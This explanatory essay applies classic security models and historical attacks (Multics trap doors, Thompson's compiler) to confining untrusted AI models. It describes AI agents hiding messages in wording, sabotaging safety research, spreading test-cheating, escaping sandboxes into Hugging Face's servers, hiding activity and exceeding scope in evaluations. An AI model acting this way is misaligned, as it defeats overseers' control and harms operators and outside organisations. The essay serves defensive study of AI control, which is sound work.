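These methods work well when a trusted person has written or checked everything visible. They do less for a report by an AI model, because the model chose the visible words, and any message hidden in the wording survives conversion to a bitmap. A second model could paraphrase the report, which would probably disrupt a hidden message, but that model would then be choosing the words and would need the same trust.

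Cleaning also treats each document separately. An agency might be willing to release any one of its satellite photographs but not the whole collection, which would reveal what its satellites can do and where it has been looking. An AI agent that produces hundreds of documents a day could leak information this way even if no single document contained a secret, so whoever approves the documents needs a record of what has already been released.

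### An author with a program's standing

Sandhu applies the star property to programs but not to people because the organisation trusts its people not to leak. On this reading, cleared people make every judgement about what a document should say, so the system can restrict programs severely.

Military practice also supports a less generous reading, in which a clearance makes a bad release less likely but the organisation still needs records and second checks. Defence organisations assumed that most staff were careless and some were dishonest, so they controlled people as well as programs. Anderson and colleagues mention approved safes and guarded rooms with control over photocopiers, and they conclude that a computer must enforce its policy whatever its users do.

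No computer can stop a cleared person from memorising a secret and typing it into an Unclassified document, so multilevel security depends on trusting cleared people not to do so. Because that trust is sometimes misplaced, organisations add investigations, audits and the threat of prosecution.

An AI model doesn't fit this division of labour. It does the analyst's job of reading the secret material and deciding what the report should say. But it is untrusted, like an ordinary program, because nobody has investigated it as they would a person and nobody can verify it as they would a labeller. Sandhu's reason for exempting people doesn't apply to it, and the less generous reading gives even less reason to exempt it.

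Enforcing the star property is much more limiting for a model than for a text editor. Harry's editor can run at Secret with little loss, because Dick's document can stay Secret and Dick can log in at Unclassified for anything else. But people usually run an AI model for its output. Some of that output can stay High, such as a summary for a cleared reader, but a reply to a customer or the code for a product has to leave High. Nor can anyone simply retype it from memory, because the model composed it.

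The nearest equivalent to logging in at Unclassified is to start a new conversation that contains only Low data and has no memory of the old one. Someone who has read the model's High answer can write a short instruction for the new conversation, and the model's reply is then Low. The release decision concerns only the instruction, which a person wrote and can easily check. This works well when the public document needs only a conclusion or two from the secret material, but fails when that material has to affect every page.

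### Who can approve an AI's work

In those cases someone or something has to examine the output itself. The Security Watch Officer is the obvious precedent, and a well-informed officer can probably recognise a secret in a message of a few paragraphs. Long technical work is more difficult. If an agent changes 5,000 lines of code and a reviewer needs a minute for every ten lines, one review takes more than eight hours. The reviewer also has to know which facts are secret, so the job requires someone who understands both the code and the High material behind it. (Whether the code does harm after its release is a separate question.)

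A hurried reviewer may approve everything, and users of coding agents already come close to doing so. It is hard to call approval a witting act when someone approves thousands of lines without understanding them.

Purple Penelope, a program from a British government agency, relied on users to approve releases. It applied the high-water mark to a Windows NT workstation but let users give their work any label they liked. To lower a label, a user had to confirm the release through a trusted path, a connection to the protected part of the system that other programs can't imitate. A Trojan horse therefore could not release anything completely unnoticed. But Anderson and colleagues point out that a sufficiently clever one could attach classified material to something the user wanted to release. The designers made this harder and added an audit trail so that investigators could trace leaks afterwards.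 A hostile AI model has an easier task because it writes the document the user wants to release.

Human review is still useful because it can catch a password in a configuration file or a paragraph copied from a secret design, which is probably how an honest model would usually leak information. Experiments by Fairoze and colleagues suggest that review does little against information hidden in the wording.

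A simple program could act as the release officer instead of a person. It never gets tired, and engineers can verify it, but a search for forbidden words misses a secret phrased in other words. A second AI model could read for meaning and get through 5,000 lines quickly. Type enforcement could ensure that every document passes through this model and that nothing alters the document afterwards, however badly either model behaves. But nobody could prove that the reviewing model judges correctly. It would be "trusted" only in the sense that its failure could break the policy. It would also have to read text written by the model it is checking, and that text might contain instructions aimed at the reviewer.

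Williams describes a control in which the system blocks an action until several people have agreed to it, simultaneously or independently. A mistake or a bribe that affects one person may not affect the others. Two copies of the same AI model don't offer much of this protection, since the same training shaped both. Operators could choose a reviewing model from a different developer and restrict it to answering yes or no, so that it can't insert anything into the document. They could then plant secrets in test documents and measure how many the reviewer catches. The results would be useful evidence only about the kinds of leak the testers had thought of.

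### When the output is narrow enough to check

A checker needs much less judgement if the output has a rigid format. Rushby's example is an encryption device between a computer and a network. The software on the computer's side handles secret text and is too large to verify. It sends the text through an encryption unit, but the packet headers have to bypass the unit because the network needs them in readable form to deliver the packets. A Trojan horse could put secret text in those headers, so Rushby adds a small program called a censor, which checks that everything on the bypass looks like a legitimate header. Rushby judges that a fairly simple censor can reduce the leak to an acceptable rate.

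An AI agent's output can sometimes be just as narrow. Suppose an agent reads secret failure reports and has to tell a supplier what to do about a faulty part. It fills in a form instead of writing an email, and the form has three fields: repair or replace, an urgency from 1 to 5, and one of 200 part numbers. There are 2 × 5 × 200 = 2,000 possible forms, so each carries at most log₂ 2,000 ≈ 11 bits. A very short program can reject anything that isn't one of the 2,000.

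The limit holds only if each answer has one permitted spelling and the form has no field for comments. The system should decide when to send the form, because an agent that controlled the timing could use it to signal. The operator also has to count the bits across all the forms, since a thousand forms can carry more than 40 encryption keys of 256 bits each. Even 11 bits may be too many if the agent can choose a damaging fact to reveal.

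An engineer who checks the answers can reduce the leak further. If the failure reports point clearly to one part, the agent can signal through the part number only by naming the wrong part, which the engineer can notice. Lampson's customer gets the same protection by calculating the bill independently. The check is weakest where several answers are reasonable, because the agent can signal through its choice among them without making a visible mistake.

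Software and research papers don't fit on such a form. Sometimes only a verdict has to be released, as when an agent inspects secret code and reports whether it passed. If the supplier needs the software itself, the operator can either have the agent write it without access to the secrets or rely on a reviewer, who may miss something.

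## Sabotage and the limits of secrecy rules

In Sandhu's payroll example, an employee who finds out the boss's salary violates secrecy, while one who raises their own salary violates integrity, the protection of data against improper change. The two Bell-LaPadula rules cover only secrecy, so a program can obey both and still ruin the data it works on. *Models of OS Protection*, a course text, describes Bell-LaPadula as a model of systems whose sole goal is to prevent leaks.

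When Tom runs Harry's text editor at Unclassified, it could overwrite PRIVATE, Tom's Secret file, with nonsense, because the star property permits writing upward. Letting programs write only at their own level prevents this, but when Tom opens PRIVATE at Secret, the same editor can still change one figure on page 40 and save the file. No information has moved to a lower level, so neither rule prevents the change.

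### Biba's integrity rules

Kenneth Biba addressed this gap in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the Air Force. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many programs of no military importance use it, so its secrecy label has to be low. But in a national emergency the military's logistics programs depend on it, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. A single label can't express both requirements. Biba therefore gave each subject and object x a second label, its integrity level ω(x), which reflects the damage an unauthorised change would do. The route database could be Unclassified for secrecy and Top Secret for integrity.

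Biba compared several sets of rules and recommended one called strict integrity:

- A subject s may read an object o only if ω(s) ≤ ω(o).
- A subject s may write to an object o only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o).
- A subject s₁ may call on another subject s₂ only if ω(s₁) ≥ ω(s₂).

The second rule stops a direct attack, such as an unimportant program overwriting the route database. The first stops an indirect one. If a logistics program uses a subroutine from a shared library to work out the best route, a saboteur can harm the program by altering the subroutine. Because Biba counts running a program as a way of reading it, the first rule requires the subroutine to have an integrity level at least as high as the program's. MITRE compares the direct attack to a knife and the indirect one to poison in someone's food. The third rule keeps a program from getting a more privileged one to do the damage for it.

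If a subject s reads o₁ and writes o₂, the first two rules require

ω(o₂) ≤ ω(s) ≤ ω(o₁).

Information can therefore move only to an equal or lower integrity level. The rules are those of Bell-LaPadula with the inequalities reversed, and Sandhu points out that the reversal is a convention. If low integrity is at the top of the lattice, information flows upward under both models, and a system that can enforce one can enforce the other.

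A single label can't serve both secrecy and integrity. Reading would require λ(s) ≥ λ(o) for secrecy and λ(s) ≤ λ(o) for integrity, so the labels would have to be equal, as they would for writing. A Secret program could no longer read an Unclassified weather report, and nothing could pass between levels in either direction. The models can work together if each has its own independent label, and several products for the military combined them this way. Windows and Android now use mandatory access control to protect their core components against tampering.

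Biba also considered a low-water mark policy, which lowers a program's integrity level to that of the least reliable thing it has read. (The integrity labels in FIDES work much like this.) A program could then lose the right to change its own files halfway through a job, and the only remedy would be to start again. Another version, the ring policy, restricts writing but lets programs read anything. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, the ring policy assumes that a program can handle unreliable input correctly, whereas strict integrity assumes that such input may contaminate it.

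All of these rules protect a program from other programs. If the program itself is malicious or, as MITRE thought more likely, wrong, controlling its access to files cannot make its results correct. Biba left that problem to program verification and assumed someone had already established that the program worked properly.

### Cohen's viruses

The first experiments with computer viruses showed how much damage could spread without breaking a secrecy rule. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. When someone runs an infected program, the virus acts with that person's permissions and can infect their programs too.

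*Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes the first test, run on a shared Unix computer in November 1983 after eight hours of programming. Cohen put the virus in a new program that drew a diagram of the file system and announced the program on the computer's bulletin board. To keep the virus under control, Cohen carried out each infection by hand, did no damage and disinfected the files afterwards. In each of five attacks, the virus gained every privilege on the system within an hour, taking under 30 minutes on average and less than five at the fastest. The virus infected even users who knew about the attack. The administrators then banned further security experiments.

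Unix let owners set the permissions, but a virus could also spread under mandatory rules. In July 1984 Cohen tested one on a Univac 1108 that enforced the Bell-LaPadula model. Cohen had never used the machine, and the programmer who helped had not used one for five years. Their virus, about 260 lines long, made its first infection after 18 hours of work. It spread from one user to another and from one security level to a higher one, without exploiting any bug.

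The rules permit every step:

1. Someone at Unclassified offers a useful program that contains the virus.
2. A user logged in at Secret runs it. This involves reading an Unclassified file, which the simple security property allows.
3. The program now runs as a Secret subject, so it may write to Secret programs, and it infects them.

The virus can't send secrets back to its author, but it can delete or alter data at every level it reaches without ever writing to a lower level.

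The Univac test was a single demonstration on a machine reserved for the experiment, so it doesn't show how fast a virus would spread among real users. Cohen had a little evidence from two Unix systems that recorded which users shared programs. On one, an infected system account would pass a virus to an average of 160 users within about a minute, while an ordinary user's account would pass it to 24 over about ten hours. A few people did most of the sharing, so protecting them would slow a virus considerably.

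Strict integrity stops the climb at step 2, provided the Unclassified program also has a lower integrity level than the Secret subject. But it leaves the problem of who may write software. The most trusted programmer should be the one whose programs the most people may run. Under Bell-LaPadula, programs can spread only from low secrecy levels to high ones, so that programmer must be at the lowest secrecy level. If integrity levels rise together with secrecy levels, that programmer also has the lowest integrity level, and no one can write a program for the whole system.

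Cohen hoped that testing and verification could raise a program's integrity level, much as declassification lowers a secrecy level. A perfect virus detector would be the simplest way to decide which programs to raise, but Cohen proved that one can't exist. Suppose a detector D correctly classifies every program. Someone can write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D classifies it as "not a virus", so D is wrong either way. People can still establish that a particular program is safe, even though no detector is right about every program.

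### Clark and Wilson's alternative

Businesses had long faced a similar problem with employees who might falsify the accounts. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had favoured secrecy, which the defence establishment needed, over the integrity that commercial users needed. Their proposal led to a three-day meeting that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The proposal rested on two main ideas, supported by an audit trail.

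The first idea is the well-formed transaction. Users may change important data only by running programs that someone has certified to keep it consistent. Double-entry bookkeeping works this way, since each payment requires two entries that must balance. The system records which user may run which program on which data, so a clerk who may run the payroll program still can't open the payroll file in a text editor.

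The second idea, separation of duty, divides a job among several people. One employee orders goods, another records their arrival and a third approves the payment. A program can check that the figures balance, but not that the goods are in the warehouse. The records are more likely to match the facts if the person who records the arrival gains nothing by lying, but this protection fails if the employees conspire.

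Clark and Wilson also provided for unreliable input, such as figures a clerk types in. A certified program must either convert the input into valid data or reject it. Biba's strict rules have no such step, so an organisation that uses them must treat every increase in integrity as an exception. Clark and Wilson made these increases an ordinary part of the system, but someone still has to decide what the certified program should check.

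### A hostile model's work

A misaligned AI model can do harm through bad work even if it never leaks anything. If an operator lets it read a secret codebase, closes every covert channel and asks for a new module, the model can write one that usually works but fails in critical situations. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, is concerned that models helping with safety research could misbehave and make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. A refusal to do the research would be visible, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) ranks it as less dangerous than work that quietly supports the wrong conclusion.

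When Lampson wrote about confinement in 1973, he worried less about a program doing bad work than about it leaking the customer's data, because the customer may notice a wrong answer. This reasoning is sensible for a tax bill, but less so for research the customer could not have done themselves.

Under Biba's rules, an operator who suspects the model should label it Untrusted, so everything it produces is Untrusted too. If it has also read secrets, its secrecy label is High. Applying both models gives the following permissions:

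| Secrecy and integrity of the object | What a High, Untrusted model may do |
|---|---|
| High, Trusted | read |
| High, Untrusted | read, write |
| Low, Trusted | read |
| Low, Untrusted | read |

This label is at the top of the combined lattice. Information can reach the model from anywhere, but the model can write only to objects with its own label. The secrecy rules keep the model's work from outsiders, and the integrity rules keep that work out of anything important inside the organisation. For example, a Trusted build system can't read the new module, and a Trusted planning process can't use the research.

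The label is correct, but the operator wanted to use the model's work. A more relaxed policy, the low-water mark, would let the build system read the module, but everything it then built would be Untrusted. Cohen noted that such policies tend to move all information toward the lowest integrity level.

Someone therefore has to vouch for the work and raise its label before the organisation relies on it. This corresponds to a release under the secrecy rules, but the person approving it has to judge whether the work is right rather than whether it contains a secret, and that can be as hard as doing the work.

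### What vouching can rest on

Tests are enough when passing them means the job is done. If a model factors a large number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. If it draws up a timetable, a short program can confirm that no teacher is in two rooms at once. The model's motives don't matter in these cases, as long as it can't change the test.

Ordinary software is harder to test because nobody can try every input. Random tests work well against honest mistakes. If a bug affects one input in a thousand, 10,000 random tests will almost certainly find it. But a saboteur can choose a fault that appears for only one value of a 64-bit number. A million random tests then have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding it. The tests may also be wrong, and then they can reject correct work and accept a program written merely to pass them.

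A machine-checked proof can cover all of a program's inputs at once. A proof checker is a program that checks that each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones. If the checker is sound and nobody has tampered with it, a hostile model can't get a false proof past it. Cohen's result about virus detectors doesn't prevent this, because the operator can require the model to supply a proof with its program and reject any program without one.

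Such a proof is enough for a theorem whose statement mathematicians have read, or for a sorting routine or an encryption function with an exact specification. A hostile model may prove something slightly different from what people asked for, so they should write or check the formal statement and its definitions. The proof also covers only the program as specified. Proof doesn't help much with work that has no exact specification, such as deciding whether an experiment was a fair test of a new safety method.

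That leaves much of research relying on review to catch sabotage, and the recent evidence on review is discouraging. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports a study in which people examined records of complete research projects, some of them sabotaged. Major sabotage distorted the main conclusion, while minor sabotage wasted money, added noise or weakened a secondary result. The auditors struggled to find the sabotage even though they had an AI-written audit and could run experiments. One researcher produced all the sabotaged records, so other kinds of sabotage might be easier or harder to find.

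*Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes a similar test with nine machine-learning codebases. Neither AI models nor people working with them could reliably identify the sabotaged versions, in which, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*, a small change to the code reversed a main result. One reviewing model, Gemini 3.1, flagged nearly everything as suspicious, which gives an operator little help in deciding what to use.

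The value of imperfect review depends on how many times the model has to succeed. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of sabotaged work and the operator stops using the model after the first discovery. If the reviewer's misses are independent, a model that has to sabotage five pieces of work to do serious damage will go undetected only about 1% of the time. A model that needs to succeed only once has a 40% chance. Human review may therefore be enough for frequent small, reversible changes, but it is a weak safeguard for a single study on which a company bases a major decision. A separate team could repeat that study's main experiment with its own code and data. This costs more than review, but it doesn't require anyone to find the flaw in the original.

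These studies measure how well sabotage can be hidden, not whether models attempt it. *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* also tests ability rather than inclination, and found that AI agents made meaningful progress on the sabotage tasks researchers gave them. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, examines inclination in four Claude models. Some of its tests give a model an opportunity for sabotage without prompting it to act, while others place the model partway through an act of sabotage to see whether it continues.

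Such tests could help justify vouching for the author instead of each piece of work, as when a person is given a clearance. Biba expected people's integrity and secrecy levels to rest on similar grounds, since someone trusted not to reveal secrets is unlikely to tamper with them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audit could justify that sort of trust in a model. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour, so the result is good evidence that the audit catches open saboteurs but weak evidence about a model that behaves well while being examined.

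### Cheating that spread among agents

When many agents work together, one agent's bad work can also affect the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About four fifths used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing a program specially to pass it. An honest agent could still submit a correct program or report the faulty test.

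In many of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs. The record usually marked each program "accepted" or "rejected" according to whether it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. The main results for gpt-5.6-luna, drawn from several experiments, were:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
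| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contains a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

The 33% came mostly from one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that programs passing the visible tests were accepted. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only four of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when the sentence was left out.

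Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

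The spread resembles Cohen's experiments in that each agent was permitted to read the work that influenced it, and the spread exploited no flaw in the access controls. The secrecy rules would have allowed all of it, because agents on the same team can share a secrecy label. The teams' automatic test also acted as a bad form of vouching, because accepting a cheat in effect raised the integrity of work that should have stayed Untrusted.

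Better vouching reduced the problem but did not end it. In one experiment, a reviewer running the same model as the worker approved only one of 172 cheats. This supports separation of duty, at least when the model has no hidden goal that would lead the two to conspire. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The record left rejected work where everyone could read it, which is the weakness of the ring policy. Strict integrity would have hidden it from Trusted agents. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread, but did not run that test.

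The comparison with viruses fails in several ways. Cohen thought a virus was about as likely to arise spontaneously as to be typed by monkeys, but some of Vaid's agents cheated with no example to copy. An infected program also runs the virus whatever its user is told, whereas the agents could refuse to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. A warning from an honest agent helped too, especially before the cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, 20% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the record called the same cheat accepted.

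The spread also depended on the task. In the large networks, cheating spread on one problem, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Replacing the agents also removed most of the effect of seeing a cheat accepted, whereas a virus stays in the files it has changed until someone cleans them. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

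## Attacks on the system that enforces the rules

A hostile program can also attack the access controls directly, which neither Cohen's viruses nor the cheating agents had to do. The mandatory rules constrain a malicious program only if the system that enforces them is sound. The star property, for example, stops Harry's editor only because some hardware or software compares two labels and blocks the write. If the editor can skip that comparison, change the labels or take over the code that checks them, it can copy PRIVATE wherever Harry likes.

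### The Multics evaluation

In 1972 the Air Force wanted to run Secret and Top Secret work together on a Multics computer in the Pentagon. Multics was a time-sharing system designed from the start with security as a main goal. Honeywell, which sold it, thought it was secure enough and turned down an Air Force proposal to improve its security. Two Air Force officers set out to show that it wasn't, and reported the results in Karger and Schell (1974), *Multics Security Evaluation*.

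The work took less than half of one person's time. Karger and Schell looked for one flaw in the hardware, one in the software and one in the staff's procedures, without searching systematically. They bought computer time on the machines they attacked like any other customer and used no privileged accounts. They could read the Multics source code, but so could every user at MIT.

A program written to test the hardware attempted a forbidden operation about once a minute for a total of 1,100 hours over a year. No component failed, but the program exposed a design error in the processor, which skipped the access check for one rare arrangement of instructions. Honeywell said informally that engineers had introduced the error while modifying the machine at MIT, and had then made the same modification at every other site.

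Testers found three flaws in the software. In one, the protected core checked an address supplied by a user's program and then looked it up again, by which time it could point somewhere else. In another, the designers had moved a privileged routine out of the core to make it faster, after considering the move and seeing no security problem. The routine could handle mistakes in its callers' input but not deliberately false input.

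All the attacks together took about 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time. The cheapest, which Karger and Schell confirmed but did not develop further, took two and a half hours and $20. They judged that a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience of Multics could have done the same. The evaluation shows that flaws took little time or money to find in what they considered the most secure commercial system of its time, though it can't show how many flaws Multics had.

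Records of activity did not help much either. Multics recorded when each file was last changed, and the staff regularly checked these dates on the system's own programs. Karger and Schell altered the programs and then set the dates back. They also practised on a second Multics machine at another site before attacking the one at MIT. The retrospective *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) argues that this preparation defeats much of the software that watches for suspicious behaviour, because such software has only one unusual event to detect and must respond before the attacker erases the evidence.

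### Trap doors and the compiler

An attacker who relies on a flaw may lose access when someone fixes the flaw. Karger and Schell therefore also planted a trap door, a hidden piece of code that does nothing until the attacker triggers it. Theirs let them read or change any word in the protected core, but only after a program supplied a 72-bit password. A tester trying a million passwords a second would need about 150 million years to try them all. Honeywell removed the trap door after the two officers described it in the spring of 1973, before it reached other sites.

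The evaluators put another trap door into the development system for Honeywell's next machine. They made it harmless by leaving out one instruction it needed to work, then confirmed that Honeywell had delivered it to the Pentagon. The 1974 report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an audit at General Motors turned up a strange error. Multicians, however, says nobody ever discovered a back door in that generation of Multics. The disagreement may be partly about terminology, since the 1974 report describes only a change that "could have included a trap door". Under either account, Honeywell unknowingly shipped an attacker's code to its customers.

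Both changes were in binary code, the form the computer runs, so they did not appear in the source code that programmers read. A customer could remove such a change by compiling the source again, which produces fresh binary code. The 1974 report then described how an attacker could survive even that, by altering the compiler:

1. When the altered compiler compiles part of the operating system's core, it adds a trap door.
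2. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both of these alterations to the new compiler.
3. The source code of the compiler and the operating system stays clean, so reading it reveals nothing.

Ken Thompson, who co-wrote the Unix operating system, later built such a compiler. *Ken Thompson's "cc hack"* reports that it gave him a secret way through the program that checks passwords at login. In his lecture on the experiment, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Thompson credited the idea to an unknown Air Force document, which Karger and Schell identify as their report. He concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people who use untrusted software, and suggested in the lecture's subtitle that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more.

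That advice doesn't help much with an AI model, because no person wrote its behaviour. A model that writes the software used to confine later models is also a close modern counterpart to the compiler, because a hostile model can put a weakness into that software. People can read the code a model writes, whereas Thompson's addition never appeared in any source code. But reviewers who looked for sabotage in research code often missed it, and a flaw in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted programs) may be just as easy to overlook.

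### Why failed attacks prove nothing

People occasionally tested a system by having experts try to break into it, and took the experts' repeated failure as proof that it was secure. In notes from the autumn of 1972, Schell and colleagues called this naive. An attack team tries what its members happen to know about, so its failure to notice a route is no evidence that a later attacker will miss it. Repairing the flaws the team does find barely hinders a determined enemy, who needs only one remaining flaw.

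Trap doors strengthen the argument, since no realistic amount of testing would have found the 72-bit password. Attack teams are still useful for finding flaws to repair, and Karger later worked in an IBM laboratory that did this. But a team's failure to break into a system doesn't prove that the system is secure, because another team might succeed. Similarly, if a developer puts a model in a sandbox and sees no escape, the model may have been unable to get out, or it may not have tried, perhaps because it had recognised the test.

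Schell's remedy was a kernel small enough that engineers could show it was correct. To stay small, it would contain only the operations that change the access records. For example, when memory runs short, an operating system has to decide which blocks to move to disk. The kernel must control the change to the records, but software outside it can choose the blocks, because a bad choice cannot by itself give anyone access. Schell expected the kernel's few functions to be simple enough to test exhaustively. Engineers could then alter the rest of the system without recertifying it.

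Popek, who wrote another part of the notes, cautioned that nobody can prove a system correct "in a vacuum". A proof shows only that the design meets stated criteria, and people have to choose criteria that capture what they mean by security. McLean's System Z later showed that a system can meet its stated criteria and still be badly insecure.

### A program that can study its surroundings

Harry finishes his text editor before he gives it to Dick, so he has to guess which operating system and version Dick uses and how the administrators set it up. If he guesses wrong, the attack fails or does something conspicuous.

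Karger and Schell guessed wrong at least twice. They based one attack on an outdated listing of a Multics program, so it jumped to the wrong instruction and caused a crash, which the staff blamed on a disk error. They also hid an early trap door in a routine that the staff was about to recompile. Both times Karger and Schell noticed the problem and tried something else, which their code could not have done.

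A capable AI model can do the officers' work from inside the system. It can read an error message, look up the software it is running on, write a new attack and try again. In the 1970s, a person studied the target and a program carried out the attack, but a model can do both.

The argument for a verified kernel still holds when the attacker can adapt. Schell and colleagues allowed the enemy complete freedom outside the kernel, and a correct kernel refuses forbidden requests however many the attacker tries or how clever they are. Adaptation does matter for every other kind of defence. An ordinary sandbox may hold against a program written in advance because its flaws are obscure or because the program's author didn't know how the administrators had set it up. Those obstacles give much less protection against a model that can keep looking for weaknesses.

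### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model caused most of the damage. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have.

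The trouble had begun in May and June, when agents in training found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. OpenAI had enabled neither messaging nor internet access for many of their tasks. In early July the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI blocked one route that agents had used to gain privileges, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages.

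By 8 July, the date OpenAI gives for the rebuild, agents had found new ways onto the internet and set up another message board. Over the following days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. By 19 July they had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A security alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that in a separate test, another internal model made itself an administrator using material that earlier agents had left behind.

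The models' response to the rebuild is the clearest evidence that they could adapt. A Trojan horse written for the old service would probably have stopped working, but these agents looked for another way in. The package service was also part of the trusted computing base, because its failure could break the isolation. Yet it was a large commercial product that served many sandboxes. An internal team had seen some of the messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand their significance. Some agents also tried to hide what they were doing, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026).

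OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to cheating. The agents searched other people's computers for solutions to their test problems. Of the problems that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but continued because they wrongly believed the test also checked how they had found it. The incident shows what capable models can do to ordinary cloud software when their task is to break software and they rarely give up. It is weaker evidence about how often a model with a harmless task would attempt a break-in.

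The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model got into an outside organisation's real systems. The cause was different from OpenAI's, and no model had to break anything to get out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says its own Claude models breached three companies during cyber tests*, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, so attacks meant for simulated targets reached live ones.

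The models reacted differently when the targets began to look real. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a system was real and carried on, while Claude Mythos 5 suspected it was real but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic found no evidence that any of them had deliberately tried to escape. Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but this rate depends on how often people misconfigured the tests as well as on how the models behaved.

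A milder incident occurred in a routine AISI test that began on 25 July. The instructions listed the simulated networks that agents could attack and named some systems that were off limits. OpenAI says that AISI identified 19 events in which models went outside the permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and models from another developer were responsible for the rest.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents found and combined previously unknown flaws without a person directing them. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Anyone confining a model therefore can't safely assume that it lacks the skill to attack a conventional system.

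### Sandboxes for a hostile model

Most agent products still treat the model as cooperative, whereas operating systems treat a running program as possibly hostile, as *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) observes. The paper compared agent products with 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found that 65, mostly protections, had no counterpart. In three popular coding agents, the model could use the command line to make a change that the file tool had refused. Rules written in a model's instructions met none of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. The model can ignore these rules, so they don't control every access, and nobody can verify that the model will obey them.

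*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor, a program that runs other software in isolation, for models that might try to learn how their sandbox works. On an ordinary computer, the hypervisor and the software it confines take turns on the same processor, and one can leave traces that the other can detect. Guillotine gives them separate processors and separate memory. The model must put every request for a network or disk in a shared area, where the hypervisor can examine it. The hypervisor can also pause the model, inspect its memory and cut it off. As a last resort, operators can disconnect the cables or flood the data centre.

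*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts an unmodified agent inside a small virtual machine and checks everything that leaves it. Some actions are hard to judge when they happen. For example, a script that an agent adds to a project may be normal setup or the start of an attack, and this may become clear only when the script runs. Kairos therefore applies a doubtful file change to a copy and lets the agent continue. Before the change becomes permanent, a person or another AI model looks at what happened next and decides whether to accept the change. Kairos can hold back some network requests in the same way, but if the agent needs the reply to continue, the decision has to be made before the request is sent.

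*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) makes the most pessimistic assumptions about the machine. It assumes that the agent has already taken over the operating system it runs on, and that the host computer's software may be helping it. Airlock runs the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines, and relies on special processor features to protect each from the other and from the host. All the agent's files and network traffic pass through the supervisor, which also holds the passwords and keeps the log.

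| Design | Trusted parts | Guarantees | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillotine | Special processors, the hypervisor, the physical safeguards and a detector of misbehaviour; human administrators in part | Operators can observe everything the model sends or receives, and can restrict it or shut it down | How to recognise misbehaviour |
| Kairos | The host computer, the isolation layer and the monitor | Every outside effect passes the monitor, nothing becomes irreversible before release, and refused effects never become visible outside | Escape from the isolation layer, covert channels, loss of service, harm from the text of replies |
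| Airlock | The processor, its firmware and the supervisor's whole virtual machine | The policy holds after the agent takes over its own machine, passwords stay out of its reach, and it cannot alter the log | Physical attacks, hardware and firmware flaws, loss of service, wrong answers, misuse of permitted services; some covert channels remain |

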